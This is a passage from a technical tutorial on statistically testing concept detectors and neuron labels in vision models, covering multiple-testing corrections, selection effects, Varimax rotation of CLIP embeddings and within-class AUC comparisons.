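Suppose detectors A and B are tested on the same 1,000 photos. Both agree with the labels on 710 and both disagree on 210, while only A is right on 30 and only B on 50, so A is right on 740 in total and B on 760. McNemar's test uses just the 80 photos on which exactly one detector is right. If the detectors were equally good, each would be right on about 40 of these, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would have a probability of about 0.03. If the same totals came from two separate sets of 1,000 photos, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.30.

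To compare two ROC AUCs, a researcher can sample photos with replacement, or whole classes if classes matter, and calculate both AUCs on each sample. Repeating this many times gives a confidence interval for the difference between the AUCs. That interval can exclude zero even when the separate intervals for the two AUCs overlap.

Sign-flip tests are useful when there are only a few units to compare. In one analysis, *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* tried all 4,096 combinations of plus and minus signs on the results from twelve grids of clues. With no effect, each grid would be as likely to give a positive result as a negative one. A researcher with twelve object classes could do the same with each class's difference in AUC between two detectors.

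### Testing many concepts at once

The title *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, shows how testing many concepts without correcting for the number of tests can produce mostly false findings. In the example, an economist collects written answers in an experiment, measures about 10,000 concepts in them with a sparse autoencoder, and tests whether each concept is more common in one group. If 100 concepts really differ, testing each at the 5% level would find all 100 at best, plus 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. Of those 595 findings, 83% would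 be false. If the tests detected only half of the real differences, 91% of the findings would be false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%. Holm's version is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of findings that are false. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/m, finds the largest k that passes, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

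| Concept | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Horns | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Metallic | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Wet | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Tall | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four concepts are significant. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps three, Holm two and Bonferroni one.

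The Bonferroni correction can have little effect on which concept detectors are accepted, although people often complain that it is too strict. With 10,000 concepts, the p-value limit is 0.000005, and an AUC of about 0.60 meets it with 200 positive and 800 negative photos. In that case, the correction rejects no detector that meets a minimum useful AUC of 0.75. It is more restrictive when concepts are rare or photos are few. A permutation test also needs at least 199,999 shuffles to reach a p-value that low.

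Corrections also remove few significant results when most of the effects are real. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) tested whether manipulating the neurons linked to a label steered a model towards that label more than manipulating random neurons did. The effect was significant for 43 of 72 labels before a Benjamini-Hochberg correction and for 42 after it. Each label had only five random sets of neurons for comparison, so a permutation p-value couldn't have gone below 1/6. The study instead used a test that assumes the random sets' results are normally distributed, which is a strong assumption to make from five values.

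Tests of different concepts are rarely independent. "Metallic", "steel" and "chrome" have similar caption embeddings, so their tests tend to succeed or fail together. The Bonferroni correction is still valid, but it is stricter than necessary because it counts near-duplicates as separate tests. The standard guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. A version that covers every form of dependence is about ten times stricter with 10,000 concepts. Dependence also makes false findings occur together. If the metallic photos in one sample happen to be brighter than the plain ones, every caption whose score depends on brightness may look significant. A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many samples, so the proportion of false findings in a single sample can be much higher.

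Shuffling the labels can account for dependence between concepts. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among photos, keeping each photo's full set together, then recalculates every concept's AUC and divides its distance from 0.5 by its standard error. The researcher records the largest of these values and repeats the process many times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the cut-off for all concepts. Near-duplicate concepts get similar values in every shuffle, so they barely raise the cut-off.

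Carlson uses a bootstrap based on a similar idea. It records the k-th largest value instead of the largest, which limits the chance of k or more false findings and so allows more discoveries. To check that k isn't too large, Carlson suggests placebo tests, which assign participants to made-up groups. Any finding is then false, so the researcher can count the false findings.

### Choosing the best of many directions

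Searching for the best direction is also multiple testing, even if the researcher reports only that one. The best of 100 independent, useless directions will have an AUC of about 0.56 on the 1,000 photos, and the best of 10,000 will have about 0.59. With only 20 metallic photos and 80 plain ones, the best of 10,000 will reach about 0.77, which would look like a decent detector to anyone who saw only that figure.

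Testing the winner on photos not used in the search solves the problem, since a useless direction will then score 0.5 on average. Setting aside half of the photos raises the standard error from 0.023 to 0.032, but this is usually worth it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) did something similar with concept directions in language models. It computed each direction from half of the data and trained a linear probe on the other half, so shared examples couldn't explain any match between them. It also repeated the analysis with shuffled labels and with several random splits. With images, each class should go entirely into one half, because otherwise a direction that recognises one species will score well in both.

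If there are too few photos to split, the researcher can repeat the entire search in every shuffle and compare the best result from the real data with the best results from the shuffled data. Shuffling only after choosing the best result would not correct for the inflation caused by the search.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the reverse search, which starts with one neuron or direction and looks for the concept that fits it best. They derived a limit on how far the measured agreement can be from the true agreement. For ROC AUC, with N images, C candidate concepts and a share ρ of images with the concept, the error is at most

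√(ln(2C/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)N))

for all candidates at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 images, a concept in 20% of them and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.11 for one candidate and 0.20 for 10,000. These are worst-case guarantees, so they are much wider than the confidence intervals above. Rarity hurts more than a long list of candidates does, since a single concept in 2% of the images already has a limit of 0.31.

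In one set of simulations, accuracy settled on its true value faster than the other measures did, but always answering "absent" still gives high accuracy when a concept is rare.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng also propose repeating the search on many bootstrap samples. If the search picks "metallic" in half of the samples and "chrome" in most of the rest, the method returns a set containing both labels, with a statistical guarantee on how often such sets include the right one.

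### Statistical tests of neuron labels

Some of the most detailed uses of these tests are on single neurons, with the neuron's activation used as the concept score. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues labelled the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network that classifies scenes. Their method, Concept Induction, used logical reasoning over about two million Wikipedia categories to find a label that fitted the images that strongly activated a neuron but not those that barely activated it. For comparison, they also obtained labels from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match neurons to words, and from GPT-4.

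They then searched Google Images for each label. They used 80% of the results to select labels, keeping a label if more than 80% of its images activated the neuron. They used the remaining 20% for a Mann-Whitney test of whether the neuron responded more strongly to that label's images than to images for the other labels. Using fresh images for the test was good practice. The last column below includes a Bonferroni correction for all 55 tests.

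| Source of labels | Tests | p < 0.05 | p < 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 25 |

Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 55, so it isn't a serious explanation. However, the p-values for Concept Induction match one-sided tests, while those for GPT-4 match two-sided ones. One of GPT-4's two failures, "urban street scene" for neuron 31, has a z-score of −2.4 and a printed p-value of 0.164. The two-sided value for that z-score is 0.016, so the printed value is probably missing a zero.

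A significant result here is also weak evidence that a label is specific. Neuron 43, labelled "central reservation" (the strip that divides a road), has a p-value below 0.00001. It was active on 97.5% of images for that label but also on 85.4% of the other images. About 6% of the images that activated it were images for that label. The z-score corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.78, so the strength of the response is more informative than its presence. For "slope", which passed with a p-value of 0.02, the AUC is only about 0.60.

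The test can't show which label is better. CLIP-Dissect labelled neuron 43 "highways" and GPT-4 labelled it "outdoor urban scene", and both labels passed with p-values below 0.0001. The comparison images for "central reservation" included night tables, teapots and shower stalls, and those for the other two labels included bedrooms and bathrooms, so any road-related label would probably have passed. A stricter test would compare central reservations only with other road scenes. The images for each label also came from a single search, which makes them less independent than the test assumes.

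*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) repeated the procedure with a different network and the SUN2012 scene dataset. Of 64 neurons, 32 passed the 80% rule, and 29 of those were significant at the 5% level. The method therefore isn't tied to one dataset, but the same weakness reappears. The neuron labelled "snowy mountain" activated for 95% of the images matching that label, but also for 53% of the other images.

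Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, tried to measure this lack of specificity. For each concept, they calculated how often Google images without it activated the neuron, and treated that rate as an error margin. They then checked whether the rate was lower on 1,050 images from the ADE20K scene dataset, for 33 concepts at four activation thresholds. Of the 132 Mann-Whitney tests, 72 had p-values below 0.05. They describe no correction for multiple testing, but chance alone would produce only about seven such results.

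Their next step is harder to defend. They took only the significant concepts and tested again, on the same data, whether rates were lower on ADE20K. The combined p-value was 0.0000006, but they had selected the concepts for showing that difference, so the test would tend to find it even if it had arisen by chance. The selection also drops cases where the error margin failed, such as "buffet", whose rate at a threshold of 20% of maximum activation was 12.4% on Google images and 25.8% on ADE20K.

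*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for neurons that respond to a single concept in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The tables described emergency patients, and the concepts were medical diagnosis codes. For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner chose the neuron-concept pair that stood out most. To account for this search, they applied a Bonferroni correction for every pair and both of their measures. Two of the four chosen pairs were significant, with corrected p-values of 0.000002 and 0.006, and the other two had values of 0.89 and 1.

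One of Knauer and Rodner's two measures could never have been significant. It ranks a neuron against the N others for the same concept, so its smallest p-value is 1/N. The correction multiplies this by twice the number of neurons times the number of concepts, which always gives a result above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that the other measure, selectivity, effectively decides the outcome. They also acknowledge that their formula assumes independent scores, although diagnosis codes form a hierarchy and neurons in one layer are related. Shuffling whole sets of codes between patients would have avoided that assumption.

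A test can also miss a bad label if it uses a poor measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two checks on measures. The first randomly removes half of a concept's positive labels, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The second adds random positives, to imitate one that is too broad. A good measure's score should drop in both cases. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 20 images out of 1,000 that show horns. Adding 20 false positives to the labels lowers the ROC AUC from 1 to 0.75, but removing ten true ones lowers it only to 0.995. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases. For a rare concept, a researcher who relies on ROC AUC alone could therefore accept a label that covers only half of what the neuron responds to.

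## Testing for structure without human labels

Testing a concept direction against human labels requires choosing a concept and labelling photos for it. In a June 2025 preprint, Zhao and colleagues test something more basic that requires neither, which is whether a set of embeddings favours some directions over others. Their null hypothesis is that the distribution of embeddings is rotationally invariant, meaning that no rotation changes it. A cloud of pure noise looks the same after any rotation, but if the points lie along a few lines, rotating the cloud moves the lines.

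### The procedure

Raw embeddings would fail such a test simply because of their overall shape and position. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that CLIP's image embeddings lie on an ellipsoid shell that is not centred on the origin. A stretched or off-centre cloud looks different after rotation even if its points are otherwise random.

Zhao and colleagues therefore begin with a singular value decomposition, which approximates the matrix A of embeddings, with one row per image, as

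A ≈ U D Vᵀ

The k columns of V are perpendicular directions. The first accounts for as much of the embeddings as one direction can, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. D contains the overall size of the embeddings along each direction. U gives each image's position along each direction, rescaled so that all columns have the same length, which turns an ellipsoidal cloud of points into a ball. The first column of U is dropped because it mostly reflects the average embedding.

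The test makes each null sample by giving every row of U its own random rotation. Each image keeps its distance from the origin but gets a random new direction, so any shared pattern of directions disappears. The test then compares the real U with many such samples on two statistics.

The first uses kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. For a column of values x with mean m, it is

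kurtosis(x) = average of (x − m)⁴ / (average of (x − m)²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its width. The test statistic is the average of |kurtosis − 3| over the columns of U.

The second uses Varimax, a method from 1958 for choosing axes. For a rotation R, let W = UR be the rotated matrix. The Varimax score is

v(U, R) = Σ over columns j of [average of Wᵢⱼ⁴ − (average of Wᵢⱼ²)²]

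where the averages run over the images i. The test statistic is the highest score that any rotation achieves. Rohe and Zeng (2023), in *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*, explain the fourth powers with a single point (x₁, x₂) at distance 1 from the origin. Since x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = 1 − 2x₁²x₂², the sum is highest when one coordinate is zero. A high score therefore means that most images have large values in only a few columns.

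The p-value comes from comparing the real score with the null samples, as in a permutation test. Zhao and colleagues also derive a shortcut for the kurtosis statistic that requires no null samples. The preprint's derivation gives a variance of 33/n for one column of n values, but the standard result is 24/n, so the shortcut is slightly too conservative. This doesn't affect the p-values computed from null samples.

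### A two-dimensional example

Suppose U has two columns and 100 images, with the values scaled up for easier arithmetic. Ten images are at each of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the other 60 are at the origin. Each column then has 20 values of ±2 and 80 zeros. In each column, the average square is 0.8 and the average fourth power is 3.2, so the kurtosis is 3.2/0.64 = 5. The Varimax score for both columns is 2 × (3.2 − 0.64) = 5.12.

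| Arrangement | Average of \|kurtosis − 3\| | Varimax score on these axes | Best Varimax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the axes | 2.0 | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| Same points, all turned by 45° | 0.5 | 1.92 | 5.12 |
| Each point turned by its own random angle | about 0.75 | about 3.5 | about 3.7 |

The first two rows contain the same structure. Both columns have the same average square, so a singular value decomposition could return either arrangement. If it returned the second arrangement, the kurtosis statistic would be lower than for a typical null sample, and the test would miss the structure. The Varimax statistic detects the structure in both cases because it searches over all rotations.

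The third row shows why the null samples are necessary. Zhao and colleagues expect the kurtosis statistic to be close to zero under the null hypothesis, as it is for Gaussian noise. Here it is about 0.75 even though the data have no preferred direction, because a mixture of long and short vectors has heavy tails along every axis. The null samples keep the same vector lengths, so comparing against them accounts for this effect.

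### Results for photographs and noise

Zhao and colleagues ran the test on embeddings of ImageNet's validation photos and on two controls. For the photos, both statistics were far outside the range of the null samples. The controls gave no significant result:

| Embeddings | p-value, kurtosis | p-value, Varimax |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's embeddings of white-noise images | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Random vectors that never passed through CLIP | 0.55 | 0.60 |

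The main text attributes these results to CLIP ViT-L/14, but the appendix describes running the ImageNet test on the smaller ViT-B/32. This discrepancy matters little because the rejection is so clear.

The p-values for white-noise images also rose as k increased, while those for random vectors varied around 0.5 with no trend. Zhao and colleagues expected the rise, since extra columns add noise and make structure harder to detect. That explanation requires some structure to be detectable at small k, so CLIP's embeddings of white-noise images may have faint structure, although the trend could also be chance.

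Rejecting the null hypothesis for ImageNet shows that the embeddings, taken together, have preferred directions. It doesn't identify those directions or show that any of them corresponds to a concept. ImageNet's photos come in classes, and clusters of dogs and trucks would be enough to reject the null hypothesis even if CLIP had no direction for "metallic". A black border on 5% of the photos might also produce a preferred direction. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't handle this kind of structured noise.

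Neither control includes photographs. Running ImageNet photos through an untrained copy of CLIP, as in the earlier control for linear probes, would show how much of the structure comes from training.

### From preferred directions to named concepts

After the test, Zhao and colleagues use Varimax to find individual directions. They decompose the embeddings again, choose the rotation R with the highest Varimax score for UD, and calculate

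Z = UDR and Y = VR

The columns of Y are the new concept directions, and Z contains each image's loading (its amount) on each of them. The aim is for each image to have large loadings on only a few directions.

This method reportedly reconstructs embeddings more accurately than SpLiCE, which builds them from a fixed list of words. But ZYᵀ equals UDVᵀ for every rotation R, so random axes in the same k-dimensional space would reconstruct the embeddings equally well, and the accuracy isn't evidence that the directions are meaningful.

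The names come from a pool of descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for ImageNet's classes. The program names each direction with the descriptions whose text embeddings have the largest inner products with it. The program always returns a name, even if nothing in the pool fits, and Zhao and colleagues didn't ask raters whether the names were right.

Their two main examples suggest that the names vary in quality. One direction, which they picked by hand, has photos of butterflies feeding on flowers and matching descriptions. They picked the other at random from 50 and describe its photos as screws, but its top descriptions mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. Perhaps the direction responds to long thin objects, but none of the four names describes that shape. Checking such names against people's judgements requires the methods for unnamed features described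 later.

*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek et al., 2026) offers an alternative to varimax for choosing axes. The method learns an invertible transformation that describes each CLIP embedding with a few active coordinates, then interprets the coordinates with text. The paper reports explanations that are better aligned with human perception.

### The identification theorem and its assumptions

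Statisticians have argued about rotations like this one since the 1930s, when psychologists used them to find abilities behind exam scores. If the underlying factors follow normal distributions, every rotation fits the data equally well, so the data can't show where the axes belong. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone wrote that a diagram with points spread evenly in a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

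Rohe and Zeng showed that the problem disappears for many other distributions. In one convincing example, they applied Varimax to citations among 22,688 academic journals and found ten axes that matched fields such as medicine, geology and mathematics, although Varimax had no information about the journals' subjects.

Rohe is also an author of the CLIP study, which adapts the theorem. It states that Varimax finds the true concept axes, apart from their order and sign, under three assumptions:

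1. The images are independent draws from one distribution.
2. Within an image, the loadings on different concepts are independent.
3. Each concept's loadings have a kurtosis above 3.

The theorem describes the expected Varimax score, so it is a statement about unlimited data.

Real concepts violate the second assumption. In RIVAL10, "wheels" is relevant to two of the ten classes and "metallic" to four, including those two. If each photo showed exactly the concepts relevant to its class and the classes were equally large, the two concepts would have a correlation of 0.61, rather than the zero expected if they were independent.

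Independence is sufficient but not necessary, and Rohe and Zeng argue that Varimax also works well with correlated factors. The columns of U are uncorrelated by construction, and lines of points in the original data usually remain visible in them. Rohe and Zeng cite Henry Kaiser, who invented Varimax. In 40 or 50 studies, he refined Varimax factors to allow for correlation, and the refined factors had an average correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

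That reassurance applies to rotating U, but Zhao and colleagues rotate UD. Rohe and Zeng warn against multiplying by D first, because Varimax then generally fails to recover the factors if the directions in Y are correlated. The CLIP study avoids this problem by assuming that the true concept directions are exactly perpendicular, which makes UD a rotated copy of the true loadings. But it's hard to see why CLIP's direction for "metallic" would be perpendicular to its direction for "chrome", or even for "wheels".

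The kurtosis assumption depends on how common a concept is. If a concept is simply present in a share p of images and absent from the rest, its kurtosis is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

If a concept's loading takes only two values, one for present and one for absent, its kurtosis exceeds 3 only when the concept is in fewer than about 21% or more than about 79% of images. A concept in 20% of photos barely passes, with a kurtosis of 3.25. The average RIVAL10 attribute, in about 24% of photos, has a kurtosis of 2.5 and fails. Real loadings are graded, so these figures are only a guide, but common concepts are likely to be a problem for this test.

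A concept present in half of the images has a kurtosis of 1, which is far enough from 3 to raise the kurtosis statistic. The test can therefore reject the null hypothesis because of concepts the theorem doesn't cover.

A kurtosis only slightly above 3 may not be enough when data is limited. In *Seconder of the vote of thanks to Rohe & Zeng*, Pensky (2023) simulated noiseless data with two factors. When the kurtosis was 9, increasing the sample from 100 to 500 rows reduced the average error from 0.17 to 0.08. When it was 3.25, the same increase only reduced the error from 0.34 to 0.30. In *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, Han and Zhang (2022) proved that recovering k factors takes a sample roughly proportional to k², and the sample size they showed to be sufficient grows as kurtosis approaches 3.

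The choice of rotation criterion also matters. Chen and Xu (2023), in *Discussion*, compared Varimax with a rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute loadings. The alternative was more accurate when half of the loadings were zero, and Varimax was more accurate when the loadings were dense and heavy-tailed. It would therefore be useful to test whether the CLIP directions, such as "butterfly feeding", appear under both criteria, because those that do are less likely to be a product of the method.

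### Removing background concepts

The best evidence that the names carry some information comes from an experiment on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Zhao and colleagues used CLIP to classify images as "a landbird" or "a waterbird". Worst-group accuracy is CLIP's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird type and background.

They split the embeddings into 50 concepts and looked for those whose top descriptions shared a background but named different birds. They then set the loadings on those concepts to zero and rebuilt the embeddings.

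| Embeddings | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 38.1% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5% | 39.0% |
| Rebuilt without background concepts | 89.6% | 60.7% |

The abstract calls this a 22.6% increase, but the increase is 22.6 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms. The abstract of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 makes the same claim.

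Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts had almost no effect, so the gain comes from removing the background concepts. This suggests that the directions with background names carry information about backgrounds. They may also carry other information, and a direction named after a forest may respond to green rather than to forests. A useful control would remove the same number of concepts at random, to show how much choosing them by name matters.

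Results on two other datasets are weaker. On iWildCam, which has wildlife photos in 182 classes, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8%. But macro recall was only 0.006. A program that gave the same answer for every photo would score about 0.005, so the gain may mostly reflect a switch to one common answer. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blonde hair and the misleading clue was eyeglasses, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.1%. Rebuilding the embeddings without removing anything had already raised it to 74.9%.

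## Separating the concept from the object class

Image embeddings cluster by object class, so a detector can agree with human labels for a concept just by recognising the objects that usually have it. Suppose a test set has 100 photos of trucks and 100 of boats. Wheels are visible in 90 of the truck photos and in 10 of the boat photos, where the boat is on a trailer. Suppose also that the "wheels" score actually measures whether a photo shows a truck. It ranks every truck above every boat, and its order within each class is unrelated to whether wheels are visible.

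ROC AUC compares each of the 100 photos that show wheels with each of the 100 that don't, which makes 10,000 pairs:

| Photo with wheels | Photo without wheels | Pairs | Photo with wheels scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Boat | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | always |
| Truck | Truck | 90 × 10 = 900 | half the time |
| Boat | Boat | 10 × 90 = 900 | half the time |
| Boat | Truck | 10 × 10 = 100 | never |

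The photo with wheels scores higher in 8,100 + 450 + 450 = 9,000 pairs, so the pooled AUC is 0.90. A threshold between the two classes gives 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0.80. The AUC is almost ten standard errors above 0.5, so the score would pass a test against shuffled labels. But its AUC is 0.50 among the trucks alone and among the boats alone.

### Within-class tests

The simplest remedy is to compare photos only with others of the same class. For each class c, the researcher counts the pairs U_c in which the photo with the concept scores higher, then adds up the classes:

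within-class AUC = Σ U_c / Σ (n₁c × n₀c)

Here n₁c and n₀c are the numbers of photos in class c with and without the concept. The truck score gets (450 + 450) / (900 + 900) = 0.50. A better detector might also rank all trucks above all boats but have an AUC of 0.80 within each class. Its pooled AUC would be 0.95, so pooled AUC hardly distinguishes a decent wheel detector from a useless one.

A permutation test can use the same restriction. The researcher shuffles the "wheels" labels among the trucks and, separately, among the boats, so every shuffle still has 90 trucks and ten boats with wheels. For the truck score, the shuffled AUCs average 0.90 with a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the observed 0.90 is typical of the shuffles. The better detector's 0.95 is more than four standard deviations above that average.

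These tests need photos with and without the concept in each class, but ordinary datasets rarely have many of both. Only 1,800 of the 10,000 pairs in the example are within a class, so the standard error of the within-class AUC is about 0.07, and even an AUC of 0.60 wouldn't be significantly different from chance. Collecting 50 photos with wheels and 50 without for each class would reduce the standard error to 0.04.

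The species-level version of CUB can't be used for a within-class test, because every image of a species has the same labels. CUB's original labels vary between images of the same species, and RIVAL10's labels vary between images of the same class.

### CLIP's caption scores within a class

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, the October 2025 paper that found almost identical average scores for bird photos with and without a concept. They paired classes where a concept belongs to only one of the two, and sorted the photos for each pair into three sets. For example, tiger cats, gondolas and the concept "tail" give photos of tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without one, and gondolas.

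They used ten combinations from ImageNet, with part annotations from PartImageNet++, ten from CUB, and nine from MonuMAI, a collection of photos of monuments in four architectural styles, with concepts such as "pointed arch". They drew photos at random, repeated the draw ten times for each combination, and averaged CLIP's scores for the concept's caption. The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.

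| Dataset | Concept present | Absent, same class | Absent, other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| MonuMAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

On ImageNet, photos that show the concept score an average of 4.53 points higher than photos of the other class. Photos of the right class in which the concept isn't visible still score 4.36 points higher, which is 96% of that difference. On MonuMAI it is 95%, and on CUB the photos without the concept score slightly higher than those with it. Almost all of the difference therefore comes from the class, or from something that accompanies it.

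The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the photos without the concept had the higher average, so guessing would give 0.50. A rate of 0.40 is worse than it may seem, because averaging over each group removes most of the noise from individual photos. With 50 photos in each group, even a weak detector with an AUC of 0.60 would put the two averages in the wrong order only about 4% of the time. But Kazmierczak and colleagues don't give their group sizes, and nine or ten combinations per dataset is a small sample. Four failures in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%.

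Labelling errors could hide a real ability. For CUB, the "present" and "absent" labels came from Grounding DINO's boxes and not from people. One combination compares whip-poor-wills with and without a "brown or grayish body". These birds are brown and grey, so Grounding DINO probably just missed the body in many of the "absent" photos. If a share e of the "present" labels and a share f of the "absent" labels are wrong at random within the class, then

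measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − e − f) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With e = 0.1 and f = 0.4, a true AUC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.65. This effect could matter a lot on CUB. It is a poor explanation for the result on MonuMAI, where raw CLIP scores had a within-class AUC of 0.55. The boxes there come from experts, according to Yan and colleagues, and e and f would have to add up to 0.83 to reduce a true AUC of 0.80 to 0.55.

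Small parts are a different problem. The version of CLIP that Yan and colleagues used divides an image into 256 patches, and a part that covers 1% of the image fills fewer than three. A detector that misses such a part has still failed, but a detector for a property like "metallic" may not fail in the same way, because that property can cover a whole object.

Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the photos without the concept also include many more close-ups, which tends to raise those photos' scores. For example, a close-up of a truck's cab can leave out the wheels while the truck still fills the frame. Within-class tests remove the class as a shortcut but not the framing, so it would help to match the photos on how much of the frame the object fills.

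### Reweighting the parts of the score

Kazmierczak and colleagues also propose a correction called CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability). CLIP's image encoder here is a transformer, a network whose layers contain units called attention heads that combine information from different patches. The image embedding is a sum of contributions from every patch, head and layer, plus a remainder. The concept score is an inner product with the caption's embedding, so it splits into the same pieces:

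score = Σ A(patch, head, layer) + remainder

The pieces for one head form a heatmap over the image. CHILI smooths each heatmap with a median filter, because transformers store some global information in isolated patches whose position means nothing. It then compares the heatmaps with masks that outline the concept in training images, and gives each head a weight w:

w = average of 1 − exp(−α × overlap)

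The overlap is the area shared by the mask and the brighter part of the heatmap, divided by the total area the two cover, and α is a setting. Heads whose heatmaps tend to be bright on the concept itself get a high weight w. The corrected score is the sum of the heatmaps, each multiplied by its w, and the remainder counts as context. The method doesn't require retraining CLIP, but it does require masks, so it loses the main advantage of caption scores, which can be computed without them.

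The table gives AUCs within the class. LTC (locate-then-correct) is an earlier method that looks for the attention heads responsible for such errors.

| Score | MonuMAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CLIP score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| LTC | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

CHILI improves on the raw score everywhere, but its best AUC is only 0.60, and it barely beats LTC on CUB. Concept bottleneck models built on the corrected scores lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on each dataset. On ImageNet, for instance, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 72.8%.

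A linear probe might do much better than any of these caption scores if it were trained on photos balanced within each class, with equal numbers showing and not showing the part.

### Checking where a score comes from

A researcher can also test which part of the image produces the score. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines whether the concept is present. One of its tests covers that region and measures how much the concept's score changes, then does the same for the regions of other concepts that don't overlap with it. If covering the wheels lowers a "wheels" score from 0.90 to 0.20 and covering the windscreen lowers it to 0.85, the detector depends mainly on the wheels. A truck detector's score might drop by about the same small amount in both cases.

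Another test by Raman and colleagues searches for the change outside the region that moves the score most. This test is very strict, since adversarial changes can cause errors even in accurate models. They conclude that the scores of many concept-based models in use depend on parts of the image outside these regions.

Localisation checks can also be too easy. Ozdemir and colleagues tested their method, EZPC, on photos of one bird species, the indigo bunting. They divided each photo into a 7 × 7 grid and found the square that responded most to a concept. For "a blue-gray body", that square was on the bird in 96.7% of photos, compared with 1.7% for "a red face".

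This shows little more than that the heatmap depends on the concept. The check covers one species and two concepts that the researchers picked by hand, and the mask outlines the whole bird. A direction that responded to indigo buntings in general would pass as easily as one that responded to blue-grey plumage. Ozdemir and colleagues report that some of EZPC's explanations reflect the class and not the image. For the class "sea", the explanations included a hammock and a paddleboard that weren't in the picture.

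Yan and colleagues used masks or locations of individual parts in their 2026 study. For each test image that shows a concept, they computed a heatmap with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate which areas raise a score. They then drew a 90 × 90 pixel window around the heatmap's peak in the 224 × 224 image and counted a hit if the window touched the part. This test is lenient, because a peak placed at random would score a hit about a third of the time for a part 40 pixels wide and high near the centre. They therefore describe the hit rate as an upper bound on how often the peak is inside the part.

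They trained a new model, EA-CBM (Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model), to look in the right place. It makes one map per concept, and the average of the map is the concept score. Besides the usual training on concept and class labels, it has three objectives that use part annotations:

- The features inside an annotated part should match that part's concept better than any other concept.
- The map should be positive inside the part and negative outside it.
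- Blurring out the part should lower the score more than blurring out another area of the same object.

The annotations are needed only for training. The table compares the full model with an otherwise identical one trained without these three objectives. All figures are percentages from single runs.

| Dataset | Average precision, without | Average precision, with | Hit rate, without | Hit rate, with |
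|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 88.2 | 88.5 | 39.9 | 83.6 |
| Pascal-Part | 90.1 | 90.1 | 35.6 | 89.7 |
| MonuMAI | 79.0 | 81.5 | 49.2 | 91.3 |
| FunnyBirds | 99.0 | 99.4 | 33.2 | 99.6 |
| CUB | 32.8 | 32.0 | 17.8 | 98.4 |
| CelebA | 73.4 | 73.2 | 64.8 | 99.9 |

Hit rates rise by 35 to 81 percentage points while agreement with the labels hardly changes, so average precision alone can't distinguish the two models. The training also needs few annotations. On CUB, part locations for 200 images raised the hit rate from 17.8% to 81.7%.

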